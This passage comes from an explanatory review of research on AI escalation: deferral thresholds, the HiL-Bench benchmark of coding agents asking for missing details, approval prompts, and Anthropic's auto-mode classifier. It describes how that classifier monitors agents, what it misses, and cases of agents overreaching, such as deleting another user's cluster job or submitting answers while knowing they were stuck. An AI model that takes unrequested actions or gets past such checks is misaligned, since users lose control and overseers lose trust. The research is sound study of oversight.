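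Training a model to compare such information with a stated threshold has proved harder than training it to use a signal. Moon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on about 2,300 trivia questions. The prompts gave thresholds of 50% and 90% but no probability, and the examples showed the right decision, to answer or to decline, without a worked calculation. The model answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold.

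Training on four thresholds instead of two largely fixed the order. The model now answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added an instruction to keep the reply to a few words, it answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. It had learned to decline under one form of prompt, and a change in wording that should not have mattered undid this. Moon's training worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure may not be general.

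Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a score for each, has also given mixed results:

- *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training with a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and a matching penalty for errors. The trained model declined about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave.
- *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports better results from training a separate model for each penalty than from training one model to adjust to whatever penalty it is given.
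- *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a newer method for training a single model to adjust its decisions to the target in the prompt.

A developer can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model, as Kudum and colleagues did for the AI code reviewers. When Wang and colleagues applied the cost rule themselves to GPT-5-nano's reported confidence, its average score at high penalties rose from −0.69 to almost 0, the score for declining everything. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a similar setup for content moderation, where a second, specially trained model estimates whether the first model's decision is right. A review there cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by the formula above, a moderator should see a case only if the first model's decision is less than 36% likely to be right.

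A threshold set outside the model still depends on accurate probabilities. Moon adjusted models' self-assessments to match their actual accuracy on one set of trivia questions, then used the adjusted assessments on a set about more obscure subjects. With a threshold of 75%, the models did worse on the second set than if they had declined every question.

### When the reviewer can also be wrong

The formula 1 − *c* / *L* assumes that the person who takes over always gets the right answer. For Wikipedia comments this is true by definition, since the right answer is whatever people decided. But a hotel clerk doesn't know whether a guest will cancel. If the clerk is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from escalating is *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, so escalating is worthwhile only when *p* is below *q* − *c* / *L*. If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation and the clerk is right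 85% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 60%.

Research on "learning to defer" takes this further by considering which cases the expert handles better. Under an older approach, Chow's rule from 1970, a model gives up the cases it is least sure of. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a system that has learned to defer may keep some of those cases, because it hands one over only if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's plus a penalty for asking. One way to train such a system is to add "defer" to its possible answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) says the expert can be a person or another model, and traces the approach to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

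Suppose the hotel clerk is right 95% of the time about regular guests and 70% of the time about strangers. With the same costs, the model should hand over a regular guest's booking when its own accuracy is below 70%. The threshold for a stranger's booking is 45%, so the model should never hand one over, because it can reverse any yes-or-no prediction that is less than 50% likely to be right. A model that escalated based only on its own doubt would send the clerk many strangers' bookings for little benefit.

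In a task with many steps, an early mistake that the agent cannot undo may spoil everything after it, so handing over in time matters more than it does for a single prediction. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent decides at each step whether to pass the task to a stronger model or continue and gather more evidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used only cases that end after one decision, and they suggest studying more complex choices in future work.

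### Who decides how much a case matters

The prompt gave the fine-tuned model the accuracy and the cost ratio, and the model learned to combine them correctly. This is useful if another system supplies reliable numbers, although a few lines of code could do the same once someone has extracted them. The model did not have to judge how much a case mattered. The loan applications differed in size, but within a prompt every error cost the same multiple of an escalation, so the right decision on a doubtful loan did not depend on whether it was for $1,000 or $35,000.

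The results on moral dilemmas hint that models do respond to the subject of a decision. In these dilemmas, a car must hit one group of people or another, and the model predicts which group a person would save. The six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of the dilemmas with a signal, and removing the signal made little difference for most models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as the models recognizing that the right answer is uncertain. But Qwen3.5-9B predicted 61% of the dilemmas correctly, above its usual threshold of 56%, and still escalated 68% of them. It may have escalated because lives were at stake, or because it treated the choice as one a machine should not make. The experiment cannot distinguish these reasons from doubt, and it contains no trivial dilemmas for comparison.

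Some newer tests require a judgment about the situation itself. In *DiscernBench* (2026), agents read scenarios set in institutions and recommend whether to cooperate, refuse or escalate. In one arrangement, three specialist agents first decide separately whether a scenario needs oversight. If they disagree, each may change its answer only because another has pointed out a relevant fact, not just to reach agreement.

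With a small change, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's method could also test how a model judges significance. The signal would stay at 80% in every case, and the prompt would describe the consequences of an error without giving a cost ratio. Suppose a review costs $50, and a wrong approval would lose the bank $100 on one loan and $5,000 on another. The thresholds are then 50% and 99%, so the model should act on the smaller loan and escalate the larger. Since its accuracy is the same for both, doubt could not explain why it treated them differently. A model with only the fine-tuning described above would have to work out the cost ratio, and it might make one up, as it did with the accuracy.

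## A benchmark of whether coding agents ask for missing information

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked each model, at a fixed point, whether to act or hand over. A coding agent gets no such prompt, and may be halfway through a task before it needs a detail that nobody gave it. It then has to notice the gap, realise that looking further won't fill it, and ask someone who knows. In April 2026 Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models, released a benchmark called HiL-Bench to measure how well agents do this. In these tests the agent asks for missing facts, not permission, since it is free to act on whatever answer it gets.

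### Tasks with gaps in them

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks from two older benchmarks. Half ask for a repair to a large software project and half for a database query that answers a question. Human annotators put three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all:

- 42% are missing details. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races but gives no time limit.
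- 36% are ambiguities. People disagree, for example, about which countries belong to the Middle East.
- 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

Many of the gaps appear only during the work. An agent can't know that a database has seven similar columns of ratings until it opens the database. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but not look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could look.

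The annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. For instance, an unstated number of retries doesn't qualify, because an experienced developer would try three. They also rejected gaps that would leave the result usable after minor polishing. As a check, models without help had to fail each task almost every time, and at least one model had to do well when given all the details.

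The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague is another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question is about one of them, the colleague returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". In a human-labelled sample, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

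The simulated colleague is less helpful than a real one would be. It rejects a question that is too broad, where a person might ask what the agent meant. It resolves only one gap per question, even if the question covers two. It also rejects a sensible question about something the annotators didn't list, which lowers the agent's score.

### How Ask-F1 works

The benchmark records whether the agent solves the task and also scores its questions. Precision is the share of its questions that are relevant, and recall (another name for sensitivity) is the share of gaps that it resolves. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

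Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has three gaps and the agent asks four questions. Two are relevant, and each resolves a different gap. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, and recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or about 0.57.

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of about 0.15. An ordinary average would be 0.44.

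### Results for the first four models

In the team's announcement of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the details. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask, the best result was 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The paper's table gives slightly different best results, 39.3% and 9.4%.

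| Tasks and model | Solved with all details | Solved when choosing when to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
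| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The share of tasks solved falls much faster than the share of gaps resolved, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it will resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how many gaps the annotators put in each task.

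Trinh and colleagues think the agents did worse on software tasks because general programming knowledge nearly always gives them a plausible way to fill a gap, so they don't notice that they are guessing. A database task is more likely to depend on a local definition, such as what counts as an overcrowded school.

### How the models failed

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type of failure. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. They asked between one and two questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. They failed in much the same ways whether or not they had a colleague to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to be useful. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed that something was missing but didn't resolve it.

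The announcement says that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, those in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. The figure comes from 9 of 20 database runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, it did the same in 8 of 20 (40%), compared with 29% to 35% for the other three models, so Claude was less unusual than the 45% figure suggests.

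Trinh and colleagues treat these patterns as lasting properties of each model family, but an earlier Scale AI benchmark gives reason for caution. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also removed details from tasks, and found that GPT-5.2 asked too much while Gemini models asked too little. The tasks and model versions were different, but a company can't assume that the next version of a model will ask about as often as the last.

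### Newer models and agent products

Scores have risen substantially since April. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, solving about 80% of all tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77%, Grok 4.7 solved 76% and GPT-6 Astra solved 65%. The top three now score within the range that the first models reached when given all the details.

Some of the rise may come from changes to the test. Claude Opus 4.6's score in the ranking has gone from 24% to 38% without any explanation, while GPT-5.4's has barely changed. Even so, the best score is now double the newer figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

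How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. In *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products in May. With its standard settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks. When it was given a second tool for asking and told that it must ask or fail the task, it solved 53%, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The best settings for Anthropic's Claude Code raised its score only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring missing details from the existing code.

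Such instructions lower the threshold for asking any question. That helps when every task is missing several pieces of information, but in ordinary work it could lead to many needless questions.

Agents can also fail after asking good questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client first, then writes the software without further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, but only 67% of its programs passed all the tests. Across nine models, the two scores correlated at 0.89. This may mean understanding the client leads to better software, or just that stronger models are better at both. Agents were told to clarify important details, so SWE-Clar is a weaker test than HiL-Bench of whether an agent would ask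 unprompted.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. This model had to identify what information it was missing, whereas the fine-tuned model in the previous section was told its accuracy and how serious an error would be. They trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks.

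The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75.

This reward implies a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25, or 0.55, to the reward, and a useless question subtracts 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward when the chance of finding a gap is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.55), or about 15%, by the formula Horvitz used for LookOut. The reward weights missing a gap 5.5 times as heavily as asking a useless question.

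Elfeki and colleagues tested the trained models on 30 new tasks of each type.

| Tested on | Ask-F1 before training | After training on the other type | After training on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Training on the same type of task raised Ask-F1 by 28 points for databases and 17 for software. The share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 24% for databases and from 1% to 7% for software. Each test had 30 tasks, so this means about four more database tasks and two more software tasks solved.

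The model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, from 4% to 12%. The researchers conclude that it learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve and acting on it. A simpler explanation is that it became more willing to ask. Before training, it found so few gaps in software tasks that almost any increase in sensible questions would have helped.

The benchmark can't easily separate these explanations because every task has at least three gaps. A model that learned to assume something was always missing would have done well in both training and the test. Trinh and colleagues do not report how the trained model behaves on a complete task, where the right number of questions is zero. They could find out by running it on the original tasks, as they were before the annotators removed anything.

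### Which gaps are worth a question

Ask-F1 gives a needless question and a missed gap the same weight. This is easier to see in another form of the formula. If each relevant question resolves a different gap, then

Ask-F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *w* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of gaps resolved, *w* the number of needless questions and *m* the number of gaps missed. Adding one to *w* lowers the score exactly as much as adding one to *m*.

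Suppose one agent asks five questions about a task with three gaps and resolves all three. Its Ask-F1 is 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75. Another agent asks two questions, resolves two gaps and misses the third. Its Ask-F1 is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. The second agent scores higher but is bound to get the task wrong, while the first has everything it needs and asked two unnecessary questions.

Ask-F1 also implies a threshold for asking that doesn't depend on the colleague's time or the damage from a wrong guess. One more question raises the expected score only if its chance of resolving a gap is more than half the current score. That threshold is about 29% for the agent that scored 0.57 and would be 45% for an agent that scored 0.90.

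The measure also counts every gap equally. Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report and doesn't know which tax rate to use or how the client wants two of the tables laid out. A question costs $10 of someone's time. A wrong tax rate would cost $5,000, and each wrong layout $50 to redo.

| What the agent asks about | Ask-F1 | Cost of questions and wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Both layouts | 0.80 | $5,020 |
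| The tax rate | 0.50 | $110 |

HiL-Bench avoids this conflict by leaving out minor gaps like the layouts. It can reasonably weight all gaps equally, since missing any of them spoils the result. An agent loses points for asking about trivia, but it never has to decide whether a real gap is too small to bother someone with. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent notices gaps than that it can judge which ones matter.

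Other researchers have tried to make some questions count for more than others. For *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues ran agents on tasks with missing details and called a detail "benign" if the agents reliably succeeded without it, which they did in 70 of 285 cases. They also measured how much an agent's success rate improved per question. But a benign detail is one that the agents could work out, and it may still matter.

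Some training methods put the value of a question into the reward:

- *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives each kind of missing information a weight, such as 1.0 for information about errors and 0.6 for implementation details. The trained model devoted 26% of its questions to errors, compared with 10% for GPT-5.
- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the answer raises the probability that a separate, unchanging model assigns to the correct result. An answer that makes no difference earns nothing.
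- *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) sets a budget for the average number of questions per task. A model on a budget has to save its questions for the gaps where they help most, much as a full queue raises the threshold for a new flag.

*CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that needs no training. The method looks for choices that would change how the finished program behaves and asks the user only about those that earlier answers haven't settled. This would remove many pointless questions, but a change in behaviour can be trivial or serious. A different date format in an internal log and a different tax rate on every invoice both change what the program does, and only someone who knows how the business uses the program can tell the agent how serious each change would be.

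## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent that has all the facts it needs may still lack permission to act on them. Most products handle this with approval prompts, in which the agent stops, shows the user a proposed command, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found such prompts in 15.

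Checking the finished code can miss damage done by a command, such as deleting files elsewhere on the computer or sending a password to someone else's server. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 40% of the harmful cases with a known outcome, the damage could not be undone. The share among all such mistakes is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a serious loss than a file they quickly restored.

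The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for example by naming a setup script without showing what the script would do. (Some reports involved both.)

### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running most commands or changing files, and users nearly always agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the share of prompts they approved at 93% in March, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

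As with the drug warnings that doctors override, the high approval rate does not prove fatigue, since most commands are probably harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can see where the agent is heading from a plan, but often not from a single command.

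To test whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

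The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a study could do harm. Developers might be more careful with a database their company depends on. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. Still, a decline with the number of prompts would match what happened with clinicians' reminders.

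An inattentive reader makes each prompt less valuable. The cost rule in the first section assumed that a flag averts the whole loss *L*. If the reader refuses a dangerous command only with probability *r*, the prompt averts *r* × *L* on average, and it is worth its cost *c* only when

*p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

The threshold is about seven times as high as for a perfect reader when *r* is 13.6%, and 20 times as high when *r* is 5%. Many prompts worth sending to an attentive person would therefore waste a tired person's time.

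Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

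### How developers say they decide

Developers have views about which actions matter. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions. Most were less willing to let it delete files (69.2%) or do something that did not fit the task (67.3%), and 61.7% said they would never give it access to sensitive data. They also considered whether they could undo the action, which is possible after deleting a file that has a backup but not after making a permanent change to the system.

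Applying these criteria to every prompt is harder. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Others approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. These are self-reports, and in Anthropic's study far fewer than half of the testers refused the dangerous command.

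Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

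Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also face more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the gap, but it gives little reason to expect that warning developers about past accidents would make them read prompts more closely.

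Developers who inspected diffs, which show an agent's changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have something concrete to look at.

Developers also differ in how much freedom they want to give an agent. Wu and colleagues asked them to rate this for 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. A default threshold that suits one developer will therefore annoy another, even when both are doing the same work.

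### How auto mode decides what is serious

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most of these prompts. A second language model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode is now usually the default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, so they appear to have overlooked auto mode, which Anthropic had announced the month before.

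Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two kinds that skip it. The first includes actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and commands the user has already allowed with a narrow rule. The second is edits to files inside the project, because developers can usually see and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. The classifier reviews the rest, including most shell commands and any changes to files outside the project.

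At launch, the classifier had more than twenty rules about what to block, in four groups.

| What the rules cover | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permanent loss and leaks | Deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside the company |
| Weaker security | Turning off logging, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Anything outside the trusted environment | Running code from an outside project, sending data to a service the user never named |
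| Shared systems and skipped reviews | Releasing software to customers, changing jobs that the agent did not create |

These rules roughly estimate *L*, the loss that a block would avert. They consider how bad the damage would be, whether anyone could repair it and who else it would affect, but not how likely it is. Like auditors, the classifier often needs facts from outside the item it is judging. Sending code to a private company repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may leak it, so the classifier now checks who can see the destination. It also checks for unsaved changes to the code before a command that could discard them.

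By default, the classifier treats everything as external except the project the agent is working on and the places where that project already stores its code. A company can mark its own servers and storage as trusted in the settings. Until it does, the classifier may block harmless work because it can't distinguish the company's servers from anyone else's.

### How auto mode judges consent

A serious action may be what the user wants, such as when a developer asks an agent to delete an old database. After checking how serious an action is, the classifier therefore has to decide whether the user authorised it.

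The rules in Anthropic's documentation differ in how much the user's consent counts. A few are absolute. In auto mode, for instance, the agent may not send secrets outside the company even if the user asks, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Most other rules don't apply if the user has described the exact action. The documentation's example is a force-push, which overwrites the stored history of a project. A user authorises one by saying "force-push this branch", but not by saying "clean up the repo".

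The classifier applies the same standard to details that the agent has filled in. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user said only "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user had not authorised the agent to cancel that particular job, which might have belonged to someone else.

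The classifier judges consent from the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, since a persuasive one might lead it to approve something it should not. Anthropic also tested giving it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions, but it then did worse at recognising overreach. When it received only the actions, it missed the least but blocked things that users had plainly requested, because actions can show that something is dangerous without showing whether the user allowed it.

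### The quick check and the slower one

The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, it reviews the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

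| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the actions that the classifier should block. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common overreach is. If overreach happened once in 1,000 actions (an invented figure), the slower check would prevent about 810 false blocks and cause about one extra miss in every 10,000 actions. It would then be worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. The slower check would also raise the share of blocks that are correct from about 1% to about 17%.

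However, a false block is much less disruptive than a needless prompt, because the agent learns why the classifier refused and usually finds another way to do the task, so nobody has to stop working. With such a low *c*, the cost rule would favour blocking quite freely.

The main reason not to use the quick check alone is that repeated blocks bring back approval prompts. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops using the classifier and goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to answer, as in an automated run, the session ends. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average with the quick check alone, compared with about 5,000 with both checks.

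This limit counts blocks regardless of how serious they were. An agent that tries one disastrous action and then finds a safe alternative may never trigger it, while an agent that keeps trying to reach a harmless but unlisted server will. The user can review recent blocks afterwards, and Claude sometimes asks for permission after a block, but auto mode usually blocks a serious action instead of escalating it.

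A refusal can also leave the agent unsure what the user objects to. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A developer who won't let the agent read a password file may be happy for it to get the password another way, or may not want it to use the password at all.

### What 52 cases can show

The 17% miss rate is 9 of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% for the quick check is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. The rise between the two checks comes from only five or six cases.

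The miss rate is also uncertain because Anthropic's set of cases includes only overreach that someone noticed, either an employee who refused the action at the time or someone who flagged it later. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things as people, its true miss rate is higher. Other researchers tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and found far higher miss rates. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites their work as evidence that automatic review is still imperfect.

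In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something in the session, such as a general request or an approval of a similar action, for permission to do what the agent was about to do. Of the three grounds for escalating, the one it misjudged was the agent's authority, not the significance of the action. The agents in *CoworkerBench* also had more trouble with the limits of their authority than with the work itself.

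This kind of error is hard to fix by adjusting a threshold for danger, because the classifier already labels the action as dangerous. Stricter instructions about consent would make the classifier block more actions that users had asked for. Anthropic says it tried changing the instructions and found no version that did more good than harm.

Past approvals are especially weak evidence of consent. Salerno and colleagues argue that someone who has clicked "allow" many times may just be tired or in a hurry, so a system should not conclude that they want the same answer in future. If users approve 97% of prompts, a system trained on their clicks would learn to allow almost everything.

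### Comparing auto mode with human review

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 (89%) of the commands that the 1,053 testers handled. The published figures are enough to calculate how often auto mode and the testers agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Human review would have added little to auto mode here. If a tester had also checked the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the number blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943. The comparison may be unfair to people, for the reasons given earlier. It also covers only clearly dangerous commands, so it does not measure false alarms.

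Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

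Users chose their own mode, so this gap may not be due to auto mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is more likely to do serious damage. If users follow that advice, manual sessions would contain more harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

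About 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, contain at least one block. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the evidence is weak because, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of just 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of a block. Someone would have to check how many of the blocks were correct to know whether they were useful.

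The evidence is fairly strong that auto mode is safer than running an agent with no checks, and reasonably good that it stops more of the obvious dangers than a person who clicks through prompts. It does not show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

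### Whether rules written by users help

Users could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading the person's bank transactions, went beyond the tasks.

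The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Person approves every action | Model reviews first | Person sets rules first |
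|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the person saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the least. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

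Broad categories are part of the reason. A rule that the assistant can never spend money also stops it from paying for a needed ride to the airport, and "never" rules did block 11 actions that the tasks required. But this does not explain the choices about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything the tasks required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Participants couldn't know that both actions would be overreach when they set the rule, and asking probably seemed the cautious choice.

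Good flagging was not enough to prevent overreach in the group with the model. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and only three of the 11 required ones, for a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 70%. The people who read those flags still approved almost half of the overreaching actions. They received fewer prompts than the people who saw all 18 actions but did not block more.

Not all of these approvals were clearly mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it, which includes phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Nearly everyone approved that call, and many people would be glad of it. Once someone has knowingly agreed to an action, the assistant has permission for it. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day, when they answered questions about some of the same actions. Participants in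 the group with rules approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take.

The participants had no real money or private data at stake, and the simulated day took only a few minutes. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action was still statistically reliable, but the difference between the rules group and the model group was not. Because the three arrangements differed in several ways, the experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risky cases, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

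Yan suggests that people should see which actions would trigger prompts before they choose "ask", and that they should be offered narrower rules. For example, an assistant could message people the user often writes to without asking, but ask before writing to anyone new. A rule like this settles most cases in advance, so the user is prompted only about unusual ones.

Claude Code similarly lets a developer leave auto mode on and add a rule that always requires a prompt before the agent sends code to a shared repository. Such prompts would be rarer, and the developer would have chosen to see them, so they might get more attention than the fiftieth prompt of a session. But Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, so fewer prompts may not be enough to make people reliable reviewers.

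## Reporting dangerous or unlawful conduct to people outside the conversation

An approval prompt goes to the person who gave the agent its task. But sometimes the concern is the user's own conduct, such as a threat to kill someone, and the people who can act on it are the police, a parent or a regulator. The user hasn't agreed to this kind of escalation and may not learn of it until a police officer arrives.

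### The Tumbler Ridge account

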